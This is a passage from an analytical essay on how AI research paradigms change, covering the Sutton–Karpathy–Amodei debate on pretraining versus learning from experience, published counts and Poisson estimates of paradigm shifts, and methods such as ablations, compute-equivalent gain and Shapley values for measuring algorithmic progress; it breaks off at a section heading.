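Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied to Sutton's interview in an October 2025 blog post called *Animals vs Ghosts*. He agreed that language models follow the bitter lesson less purely than their builders like to think, because their data comes from humans and is finite. But he thought Sutton's comparison with animals left out evolution. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour or so because a great deal is already built into its brain, and it could never learn this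 by moving its legs at random. Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point without rerunning natural selection. He thought developers were building something unlike an animal, a kind of ghost distilled from human documents, which may still be extremely useful.

Amodei made almost the same argument to Patel. A language model starts from random weights while a human brain does not, so he placed the model's training between evolution and a person's learning. He placed what a model learns within a long prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A person would need days or weeks to read a million-token prompt. He thought this might be enough for most purposes without any learning after deployment, and he saw a good chance that developers would make such learning work within a year or two.

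Patel asked why companies pay for training exercises on how to use Slack or a web browser if models can learn so well from their prompts. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to build general skill, not to cover each program. Patel also said he had tried having models pick the best clips from an interview. They did a seven-out-of-ten job, and he had no way to help them improve over the following months as he would with a human editor. He suggested that models may have improved so fast at programming because a codebase already contains, in writing, much of what a new employee would have to learn.

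On human data, however, Patel sided with the developers. In an essay after the Sutton interview, he treated imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary and compared human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was a sensible way to power the first factories. AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero did better without them, but that shows only that human data stops being useful at some scale, not that it does harm. For proteins, AlphaFold 2's predictions similarly became training data for simpler models.

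The Go results give Sutton some support, because AlphaGo Zero easily beat the version that started from human games. But even random play in Go ends with a winner, so a program that knows nothing gets a useful signal from its first game. A network that types random characters will never prove a theorem or fix a bug, and without an occasional success it has nothing to learn from. Pretraining supplies those first successes. This seems to me the best reason to start from human text. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, but that doesn't address this reason.

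RLVR strengthens the reply, since it lets a model learn from the consequences of its own attempts. A coding model trained this way has two of Silver and Sutton's four features, since its rewards are grounded and it acts in a real software environment. It lacks a continuous stream of experience, because each exercise ends and the weights stop changing after training, and its reasoning still begins in human language. Sutton has become a little warmer about this direction. He told Jin that he was disappointed by eight years of concentration on human data, but that the arrival of agents was letting the field explore learning from experience again.

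### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that new theorems lie beyond what existing human data can capture. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. No proof existed before then, so no training set could have contained one. The claim that systems built on language models can only recombine what people have written is therefore true only if "recombine" covers most of what mathematicians do.

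The result is less of a problem for Sutton's position than for the cruder one. He and Silver argued in their paper that imitation alone would fall short and that trial and error would succeed, and developers had added a great deal of trial and error by the time of this result. The result does count against the idea that human text is a dead end as a starting point. Nobody has yet worked out how much imitation and trial and error each contribute to a result of this kind.

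He had also already conceded that such systems can have goals in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds without an experiment, but a proposed drug takes years to test, and a failed test may reveal little about why the drug failed. The problem also came from Bernhard Riemann, whereas OaK is meant to produce agents that find their own problems. Systems that regularly posed questions mathematicians found worth pursuing would weaken that reply.

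### What researchers expected in 2025

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of those asked, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Four months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that Patel put to Sutton, and twenty months later the Riemann proof came. These events suggest that many respondents underestimated how far the approach would go, but they can't prove the respondents wrong, because the question wasn't about mathematics and people still disagree about whether any system should be called generally intelligent.

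One defence of the respondents is that the leading models still can't learn on the job, which many sceptics regard as part of general intelligence. A weaker defence is that the respondents meant pretraining alone and that reinforcement learning later changed the approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and DeepSeek had published its method in January 2025, so the technique was already current by March.

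### Observations that would favour each side

The most direct test would be to pretrain models on no human text, a hundredth of it and all of it, then give each the same reinforcement learning at several budgets. Sutton's view implies that the pretrained models' advantage will shrink as the budget grows and eventually reverse, as it did in Go. If the advantage stays constant or grows, pretraining is worth keeping permanently. The model with no text might never get its first reward on hard tasks, which would also be informative. Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab are in effect running the no-text part of this experiment, but without a matched comparison.

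A second test is whether models can learn on the job. Amodei guessed in February 2026 that within one to three years a model would match a human video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes. If models do this by early 2029 with longer prompts and better notes, frozen weights matter less than Sutton thinks. If they still can't, but some smaller system that updates its weights can, Sutton's diagnosis was right. The hardest result to interpret would be a language model whose weights keep changing after deployment, because Amodei would call it more scaling and Sutton would call it learning from experience. It would count as a paradigm shift only once most leading work had adopted it.

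Evidence from tasks whose results can't be checked quickly, such as planning experiments or judging a manuscript, would bear on Amodei's main doubt. If his analogy with GPT-2 is correct, training on code and mathematics should make models better at these tasks too. If models improve only on tasks that programs can score, that would favour Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun, but it would not show which of them is right.

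Sutton told Jin in July 2026 that in eight years (2034) the field would accept learning from experience as widely as it now accepts language models. For general intelligence he cited a median estimate of 2040, which might be ten years too late or twenty years too early.

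## How often the dominant method has changed

Sutton's forecast that AI researchers will accept learning from experience by 2034 is bold if the dominant method changes every thirty years, but not if it changes every three. Published counts support both figures, mainly because they are counts of different things.

### Counts based on publications

Histories of the whole field show the fewest changes. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews, archives and computational analysis to divide AI research into three eras, with two changes in 66 years: symbolic (1955–1987), benchmarking (1987–2011) and deep learning (2012–2021, when the history ends).

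The first of these changes began when people started judging the work differently. Funding dried up when symbolic AI didn't live up to its early hype, and the US government then steered the field towards benchmarks that scored programs only on predictive accuracy. Statistical methods did well by that standard. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning later took over because it gained the most from large datasets and better computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. This is close to Sutton's view, but Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks have discouraged researchers from exploring anything except larger models. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning is so opaque that researchers find it hard to judge by other standards. If that is right, the next change could take longer than the last one.

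Cristianini analysed the contents of AI's longest-running conference series and focused on one recent transition, to data-driven methods. He was looking for new success stories, a standard that few changes will meet.

Counting words in abstracts gives a higher number of changes. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked the words in every abstract in the AI section of the online archive arXiv, from 1993 onwards. She found three major trends in 25 years: a move from hand-written knowledge to machine learning by the early 2000s, a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s, and growth in reinforcement learning in the few years before 2019. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became rarer, while "data" and "performance" became more common.

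Hao also described a longer history in which a different technique dominated almost every decade, from neural networks in the 1960s to support vector machines in the 2000s and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different, so deep learning might soon be replaced, but it has not been. The transformer appeared 17 months before Hao's data ended, but it is not among her three trends.

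Topic counts can also miss a shift in how researchers train models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Papers with "language model" among their keywords numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose almost as abruptly. Reinforcement learning grew smoothly, from 138 papers to 1,202, but the conferences grew eightfold, so its share of papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. These figures barely reflect that reinforcement learning became a standard stage in training the leading language models during those years.

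A change in methods can also affect researchers' careers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, by Honglin Bao and Kai Li, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. Before 2013, sticking to familiar topics made no clear difference to how well their papers did. From 2013 on, work that was 10 points closer to a researcher's earlier papers, on a 100-point scale of similarity, ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. This effect is small, and researchers who stuck to familiar topics still published more papers. Bao and Li chose the date of the shift from the field's history instead of searching for it in the data, so their result confirms that something changed around 2012 but can't show how many similar changes there have been. Repeating the analysis around 2017 and 2022 would be a good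 way to compare shifts.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the transformer and large language models. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across keywords in 7.2 million computer science papers. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, even through the deep learning boom, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which looked at topics within AI research, found that inequality fell until about 2012 and then began to rise. Both findings can be right, because deep learning may have concentrated AI research several years before it affected the rest of computer science.

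### Lists based on judgement

The AI researcher Jack Morris counted four breakthroughs in a 2025 essay, reprinted as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He argues that each mattered because it opened a new source of data:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers and language models (2017) | Text from the web |
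| RLHF (2022) | People's judgements of good text |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris thinks the architectures were replaceable. He describes researchers who spent about a year developing a rival to the transformer, only to find that it performed about as well when trained on the same data. He therefore expects the next shift to come from a new source of data, perhaps video or robots. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* had earlier suggested that better datasets might bring breakthroughs ten times faster than better algorithms alone.

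Morris's list usefully corrects histories that mention only architectures, but his claim that each breakthrough was the first large-scale use of its data source is too strong. Researchers were already building huge tables of phrases from web text by 2009, as Halevy, Norvig and Pereira described, so the transformer helped them get more out of a source they already had.

The Median Group, a small research organisation, worked from a much longer list of technical insights. Its model, described in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, assumes that AI advances by accumulating insights that improve capability without using more resources. The user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights researchers have already found, and the model calculates how long finding the rest will take.

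A simplified version shows how much the wait depends on the guess. Suppose researchers have found 100 insights and find two more each year. If those 100 are 80% of the total, 25 remain and finding them will take 12.5 years. If they are 50%, it will take 50 years, and if they are 10%, it will take 450. The list of past insights helps to set the rate, but it can't be used to work out how many are left. The model's assumption that extra computing power won't be enough to keep AI advancing is also nearly the opposite of Sutton's position.

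### When a shift happens

The table below applies the working definition of a paradigm shift. The dates are approximate.

| Change | First recognisable version | Wide adoption | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules to statistical machine learning | 1959, a draughts program that learned from play | Around 2000 | About 40 |
| Hand-designed features to deep neural networks | 1986, training several layers by backpropagation | 2012–2014 | 26–28 |
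| Recurrent networks to transformers | 2017 | 2019–2022 | 2–5 |
| Training for one task to pretraining on text | 2015, a recurrent network pretrained on text and then adapted | 2019–2020 | 4–5 |
| Pretraining alone to pretraining plus RLHF | 2017, learning simulated tasks from human comparisons | 2022–2023 | 5–6 |
| Adding RLVR, which produced reasoning models | 2022, language models trained on their own correct solutions | 2024–2025 | 2–3 |

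Most of these shifts could be dated differently. Morris puts RLHF in 2022, when OpenAI used it to make a language model follow instructions, but OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method five years earlier. He also traces next-word prediction to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models to 1992. If each shift is dated by its underlying idea, there may have been none since 2012.

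The lags seem to have shrunk from decades to a few years. Some of this shrinkage is probably real, because researchers now share their work faster and companies have the computers to try new ideas at scale. But the table leaves out ideas that have not yet caught on. An idea from 2018 that will take 28 years to catch on can't appear until 2046, so the recent rows contain only ideas that caught on quickly.

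Even the undisputed change from recurrent networks to transformers has no single date. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) used a language model to classify the methods in thousands of abstracts about language processing. Recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from nothing to 47%. In computer vision, hand-designed features fell from 45% in 2010 to 1% in 2019, while deep convolutional networks rose from nothing to about 79%.

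Ustyuzhanin and colleagues wanted to detect such shifts early. A common citation-based measure tracks whether later papers cite a new work instead of its predecessors. It needs five years of citations, so it could not have registered the transformer before 2022. The signal they used instead, the share of relevant papers that assumed recurrence, crossed its threshold in early 2016, five quarters before the transformer paper. But it crossed because the use of recurrent networks was rising, from an average of about 20% of those papers to 61%. The decline came afterwards, and I don't think anyone watching the signal in 2016 could have told that a replacement was coming. The result suggests adding the move to recurrent networks as another candidate for the list, since it also changed the method that most work on language used.

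If ideas continue to take two to six years to go from publication to wide adoption, researchers have probably already published the idea behind any shift that most leading work adopts by the end of 2029, but identifying it now is difficult. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for topics that were new, growing fast and present at several conferences in 2022. They flagged 71 of 223 topics, and 19 of those (27%) at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025, twice the rate for all topics. The method missed 11 of the 30 topics that tripled. Tripling was also easier than it sounds, because the conferences themselves had more than doubled in size.

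### Sudden jumps in other technologies

A change of method need not cause a jump in performance. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for jumps in 37 technological trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings. The research group AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the previous rate, it delivered at once. The clearest jump came from nuclear weapons in 1945, which were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Over the previous thousand years or so, explosives had improved only from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective.

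Ten events each clearly delivered more than a century of progress. Such jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year but accounted for 14% of all progress. AI Impacts (2015) describes such frequencies as a loose upper bound because it had picked trends in which it expected to find jumps.

Neither of the AI trends, in ImageNet errors and in the rating of the best chess program, had a jump worth ten years of progress. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous ImageNet trend, though that trend covered just two years. The chess series ran from 1984 to 2018 and ended before Stockfish adopted its learned evaluation, but that change was worth only about a year of ordinary progress.

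The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, helps to explain the difference. It was about four times as fast as the best ships, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't compete for the record until they had the range to cross an ocean. When a new method can compete from the start, as in the crossing curves used earlier to illustrate Sutton's argument, it overtakes the old one smoothly, and researchers may all switch to it without any visible break in the trend. So AI Impacts' figure of 0.1% doesn't estimate how often paradigm shifts occur, and frequent shifts would not imply frequent leaps in capability.

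### Estimating the rate

The simplest way to turn a count into a forecast is a Poisson model, which assumes that shifts arrive independently at a constant average rate, λ. The chance of no shift in the next t years is then e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the calculation averages over its plausible values, given n shifts in the past T years. With a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption that has about the effect of adding half a shift to the count, the result is

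P(at least one shift in t years) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^(n + ½)

The last five shifts in the table fall between 2012 and 2026, so n is 5 and T is 14. For the next three years, T/(T + t) is 14/17, or 0.824. Raising that to the power 5.5 gives a 0.34 probability of no shift, so the chance of at least one is 66%. The 90% interval for the rate is 0.16 to 0.70 shifts a year, or between one every six years and one every seventeen months.

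Other counts give quite different answers. The last column leaves out deep learning's arrival in 2012, for a reason explained below.

| What counts as a shift | Shifts since 2012 | Chance of another within three years | Chance if the 2012 shift is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New architectures only: deep networks and transformers | 2 | 38% | 25% |
| Lu and colleagues' three breakthroughs | 3 | 49% | 38% |
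| Morris's four breakthroughs | 4 | 58% | 49% |
| Architectures and training signals, with pretraining counted separately | 5 | 66% | 58% |

The answer varies by almost 30 percentage points depending on the definition used, and more data about the past would not settle which definition to choose. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), for example, identifies breakthroughs by the dominant ideas they displace, as the transformer displaced a recurrent design from 1997. By that standard RLHF and RLVR would not count, because developers use them in addition to pretraining, not in place of it. The low count suits a reader who wants to know whether language models will be replaced, and the high count suits one who only wants to know whether developers will train models differently in three years.

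Scott Alexander made a similar estimate in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Transformers were nine years old, so he gave even odds of an equally revolutionary method within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. This matches the Poisson formula with T = 9 and an exponent of 1, since 1 − 9/12 is 25%. If he had started from reasoning models, which were two years old, the same rule would have given a 60% chance within three years (1 − 2/5).

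### Why the estimate is weak

People start the 2012 to 2026 window in 2012 because a shift happened that year. Counting that shift exaggerates the rate, so the table's last column leaves it out. A longer window lowers the estimate much further. Six shifts in the 71 years since 1955 imply only a 24% chance of another within three years.

The count also depends on hindsight, because people recognise a shift after it has succeeded. A list drawn up in 2026 can't include ideas from 2025 whose importance isn't yet clear, and an earlier list may include ideas that turned out not to matter. Hao's decade-by-decade history contains about five changes of technique in 60 years. At that rate, the formula would have given roughly a 50% chance in January 2019 that another technique would replace neural networks by the end of 2026. None did, but most leading work adopted transformers, pretraining, RLHF and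 RLVR over those eight years, so the count is zero if a shift means replacing neural networks and four if it includes changes in how they are built and trained.

The shifts were not independent either. RLHF and RLVR both start from a pretrained model, and pretraining became much more useful once developers had transformers to scale up. Events that help cause each other come in clusters, so the true uncertainty is wider than the model's. Grace found clustering in other technologies too. Of the 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Another shift is therefore more likely than the formula implies if AI is still in a cluster and less likely if the cluster has ended, but with so few cases it is hard to tell which. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that conceptual breakthroughs are hard to forecast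 from past trends, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls predicting the effects of true paradigm shifts "near impossible".

Growth in the number of researchers is the best reason to expect faster change. Four of the five shifts came after the start of 2017. Applied only to the nine years from 2017 to 2025, the formula gives a 73% chance of another shift within three years. If shifts instead arrive in proportion to the number of papers, and Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences keep publishing 19,800 a year, the chance is 92%. Alexander also expects growth in the number of researchers, and eventually research by AI, to bring new paradigms sooner than Lindy's law predicts.

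The record since 2017 doesn't fit that assumption very well. Three of the four shifts had appeared by the end of 2022, when the conferences had published only 43% of the papers. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that each breakthrough draws researchers away from the variety of ideas the next one would need. More than half of the computer scientists who changed subfield moved into AI. The number of ideas in active use rose after each breakthrough and then fell, more steeply after the transformer than after AlexNet. It also seems to have begun falling in the current wave, though Lu and colleagues want more years of data before drawing a firm conclusion about language models. If they are right, adding researchers will do little to speed up the next shift while most of them work on the same method.

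## How the worth of a new method is measured

Counting changes of method treats them all as equally important. To find out how much one method contributed, researchers usually start with an ablation, in which they remove the method and measure how performance changes, as Wu did with KataGo's components. Ablations are easy to get wrong, and reported gains have often shrunk when other teams repeated the comparison more carefully.

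### Weak baselines

Optimisers show how this happens. An optimiser is the rule that sets how far each parameter moves after every batch of text. Most developers use AdamW, and the inventors of rival optimisers have claimed that theirs reach the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten rivals with AdamW on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, with each optimiser's settings tuned separately.

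The usual AdamW baseline turned out to be weak. Several earlier teams had copied its learning rate, which sets the size of each step, from GPT-3. A better rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Another optimizer could therefore seem to double the speed of training without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

To turn a difference in loss into a speedup, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss for each model size:

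L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. If a rival reached some loss after 10 billion tokens and the curve showed that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup was 1.3. By this measure, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as fast on small models but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved benchmark scores. Rankings could also reverse late in training, so stopping a test early could give the wrong result.

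Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed that the speed advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. They suspected that the larger models in such comparisons had the wrong settings, because the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, and by a different amount for each optimiser. With their rules for adjusting the settings, Muon, one of the fastest rivals, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues had predicted their settings for the largest models from smaller runs and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so their largest comparison may have favoured AdamW.

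Such disputes are hard to settle because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. The effect of a small tuning mistake can therefore be as large as the gain a researcher is trying to measure.

### Re-tests of transformer designs

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase. The majority brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had originated in that codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

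Unlike Wen and colleagues, Narang and colleagues kept nearly all settings fixed, arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. As a check, they tried 25 further configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. The best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. A fixed-settings test is useful to a developer who wants to drop a new component into an existing system. But when the test shows no gain, the idea may be bad or may only need different settings.

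Their test did pick out several changes that lasted. Developers now routinely use two of the minor ones, the SwiGLU activation function and RMS normalisation. Many also use mixture of experts, which divides part of each layer into many small networks and runs only a few for each token.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with 20 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, and its average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, though three runs give only a rough estimate of random variation. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false result by chance. Only two modifications still showed a gain after this correction.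 Softpick, which sets weak connections between words to exactly zero, raised the average from 48.3% to 49.2%. HybridNorm also showed a gain, but it failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, although different settings might have worked.

The choice of measure mattered even more. Replacing the standard attention calculation with one based on the sigmoid function raised the loss by 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. Another change to attention raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered the average by 6 points. A comparison based on loss alone would have ranked the sigmoid version higher, even though it scored 10 points lower on the benchmarks.

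### Components that overlap

Researchers often estimate a field's total progress by multiplying the gains from separate ablations, which can greatly overestimate the total. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017. Reversing them one at a time suggested a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33.

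They attribute this to components adapting to each other. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping engines exaggerates how much engines have improved. The figure of 1.33 is also rough. It comes from fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7. Overlap can also hide a component's value. If two components prevent the same failure, removing either one does nothing, but removing both ruins the system.

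### Compute-equivalent gain as a function

Wen and colleagues' speedup is a form of compute-equivalent gain, which can be written as a function of scale. If the new method trained with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method trained with compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at C. For example, if the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, then f(10²⁴) is 4.

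Scaling laws determine whether f is constant. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is aC^(−α) for the old method and a′C^(−α′) for the new one. Setting the old loss at C equal to the new loss at C/f and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) · C^(1 − α/α′)

As with the earlier curves, the gain is constant if the exponents are equal and grows if the new method has the larger exponent. If both exponents are 0.1, a new method whose removable loss is always 7% lower has a gain of about 2 at every scale. If the old method's exponent is 0.08 and the new method's is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by four.

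Gundlach and colleagues found one gain that stayed nearly constant as compute increased and another that grew. Their modern transformer and the version with the four improvements reversed had almost the same exponent, so the gain between them was nearly constant. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language work before it, grew with compute because the transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. From these results, the research institute Epoch AI puts the gain at 6.3 for a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP and at 26 for one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶. The larger figure requires extending the LSTM's curve beyond the largest LSTM that the team trained.

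A method whose gain grows with scale may look useless in a small experiment. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) cites a test in which Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer the same compute as a convolutional network from 1989. The transformer did poorly. A researcher with only that much compute would have had good reason to abandon the idea.

The gain also depends on how good a result both methods have to reach. In the earlier example of Sutton's argument, a hand-built method had error 0.3 + 0.2 · C^(−0.05), which can never fall below 0.3, and a general method had error C^(−0.10). The table shows how much compute each needs to reach a given error, as a multiple of the starting amount.

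| Target error | Hand-built method | General method | Gain from the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 million | 9,500 | 110 |
| 0.35 | 1.1 trillion | 36,000 | 30 million |
| 0.30 | Never reaches it | 170,000 | Undefined |

Real comparisons are less extreme, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice between an easy and a hard target in image recognition can change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold.

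### The old method chosen for comparison

Gundlach and colleagues show how much the reference method matters with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers. Each model is trained with more compute than the last, but none introduces a new idea. Their gain over the LSTM still rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The gain doesn't rise at all when the reference is an ordinary transformer, because the calculation assumes that mixture of experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale.

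That factor of 2 may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites one estimate of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another of 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. If the gain does grow this way, the comparison with ordinary transformers would show some progress too. But a developer who already uses these models can't expect a rise measured against the LSTM to continue once compute stops growing.

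### Davidson's two measurements

Even with the old method fixed, there are two natural ways to measure a year's progress. Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrates the difference with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a better one in 2026 with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to their scaling curve, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. By one measure, the gain is therefore 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

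The company could also train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only the 10²⁵ FLOP it used in 2025. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5. In the notation above, f(10²⁶) is 3.3 and f(2.5 × 10²⁵) is 2.5, so the two results are values of the same function at different scales.

The figure of 3.3 measures how much more compute the company would have needed to build the same model without the new algorithms. The figure of 2.5 measures how much the algorithms would have helped if the company had had no more compute than the year before. Davidson needs the 2.5 because he wants to know whether automated research could speed up while compute stays roughly constant.

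The difference between them is modest because the company's compute only tripled. It can be much larger if researchers measure a method years after discovering it. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1 in training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in runs of 10²⁵. Someone who measured only the large runs would credit the original discovery with a gain of 4, though most of that gain came with the extra compute.

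### Dividing the credit

Davidson's numbers also show why it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from compute and how much from algorithms. Each entry below is the effective compute, meaning the compute that the 2025 algorithms would need to reach the same performance.

| | Trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | Trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithms | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 algorithms | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

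Effective compute rose tenfold. If the company adds the hardware first, compute contributes a factor of 3 and the new algorithms then contribute a factor of 3.3. If it changes the algorithms first, they contribute a factor of 2.5 and compute then contributes a factor of 4. The total is 10 either way, and there is no numerical reason to prefer either order.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Because the contributions multiply, the average is geometric, which gives √(3.3 × 2.5), or 2.9, for algorithms and √(3 × 4), or 3.5, for compute. These also multiply to 10. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms receive 46% of the credit and compute 54%.

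Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for image recognition, adding data as a third factor, which makes six possible orders. For the improvement from AlexNet to the residual network ResNet-50, they gave algorithms 65% of the credit and compute 35%. From AlexNet to a large Vision Transformer, they gave algorithms and compute 44% each and data 12%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same method to text.

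These percentages depend on models that nobody has trained, such as a network with AlexNet's algorithms and the Vision Transformer's budget. Their accuracy has to be estimated with a fitted formula. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, algorithmic progress is any improvement over time with compute and the number of images held fixed. Epoch AI points out that such formulas assume all developers have equally good methods on any given date, which is false.

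Shapley values can't settle Sutton's argument either. Suppose an old method no longer improves with more compute, and its replacement works no better at small scale. Neither more compute nor the new method helps alone, but together they produce the whole gain. The Shapley value assigns half the gain to each, but this split follows from the formula and doesn't show that each caused half. Sutton values methods because they can use more computation, so much of what he cares about is this joint contribution.

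### What the measures leave out

A compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old method could match the new one if given enough compute, which is sometimes false. A language model that can read only 1,000 words at a time can't spot a contradiction between the first and last chapters of a novel, however much compute was used to train it. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, separates efficiency gains, which let AI use the same compute to do more of the research tasks it can already do, from capability gains, which let it take on new ones. In his model of automated research, neither kind of gain can substitute for the other.

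The benefit of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is especially hard to express as a gain in compute. Forethought knows of no work that has plotted this benefit against training compute. Small models may succeed at the tasks too rarely to learn much, and this training follows several other stages whose quality also varies. The method may help most on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

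Counting FLOP misses other benefits too. FlashAttention runs a transformer's attention calculation faster and with less energy, without reducing the number of operations. Some kinds of normalisation save little compute but make training much less likely to fail.

None of these tools can measure the value of the later work that an idea makes possible. An ablation of residual connections in 2015 could have measured their effect on errors in classifying photographs, but not the strength they later added to AlphaGo Zero, or their value to the transformer, which has used them from the start. A Shapley calculation also misses this value, because it assigns the gains from later algorithms to the years in which those algorithms appeared. Mixture of experts may be another example. Narang and colleagues found in 2021 that it helped a small transformer, but researchers have since found better ways to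 increase the number of experts, and no experiment in 2021 could have measured what those would add.

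## Whether progress came from a few large ideas or many small ones

According to published estimates, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given quality by a factor of thousands or tens of thousands between 2012 and 2023. At the largest scale, most of that reduction may come from the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data. These two changes matter less in small models, where minor improvements make up more of the total.

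### How much compute better methods saved

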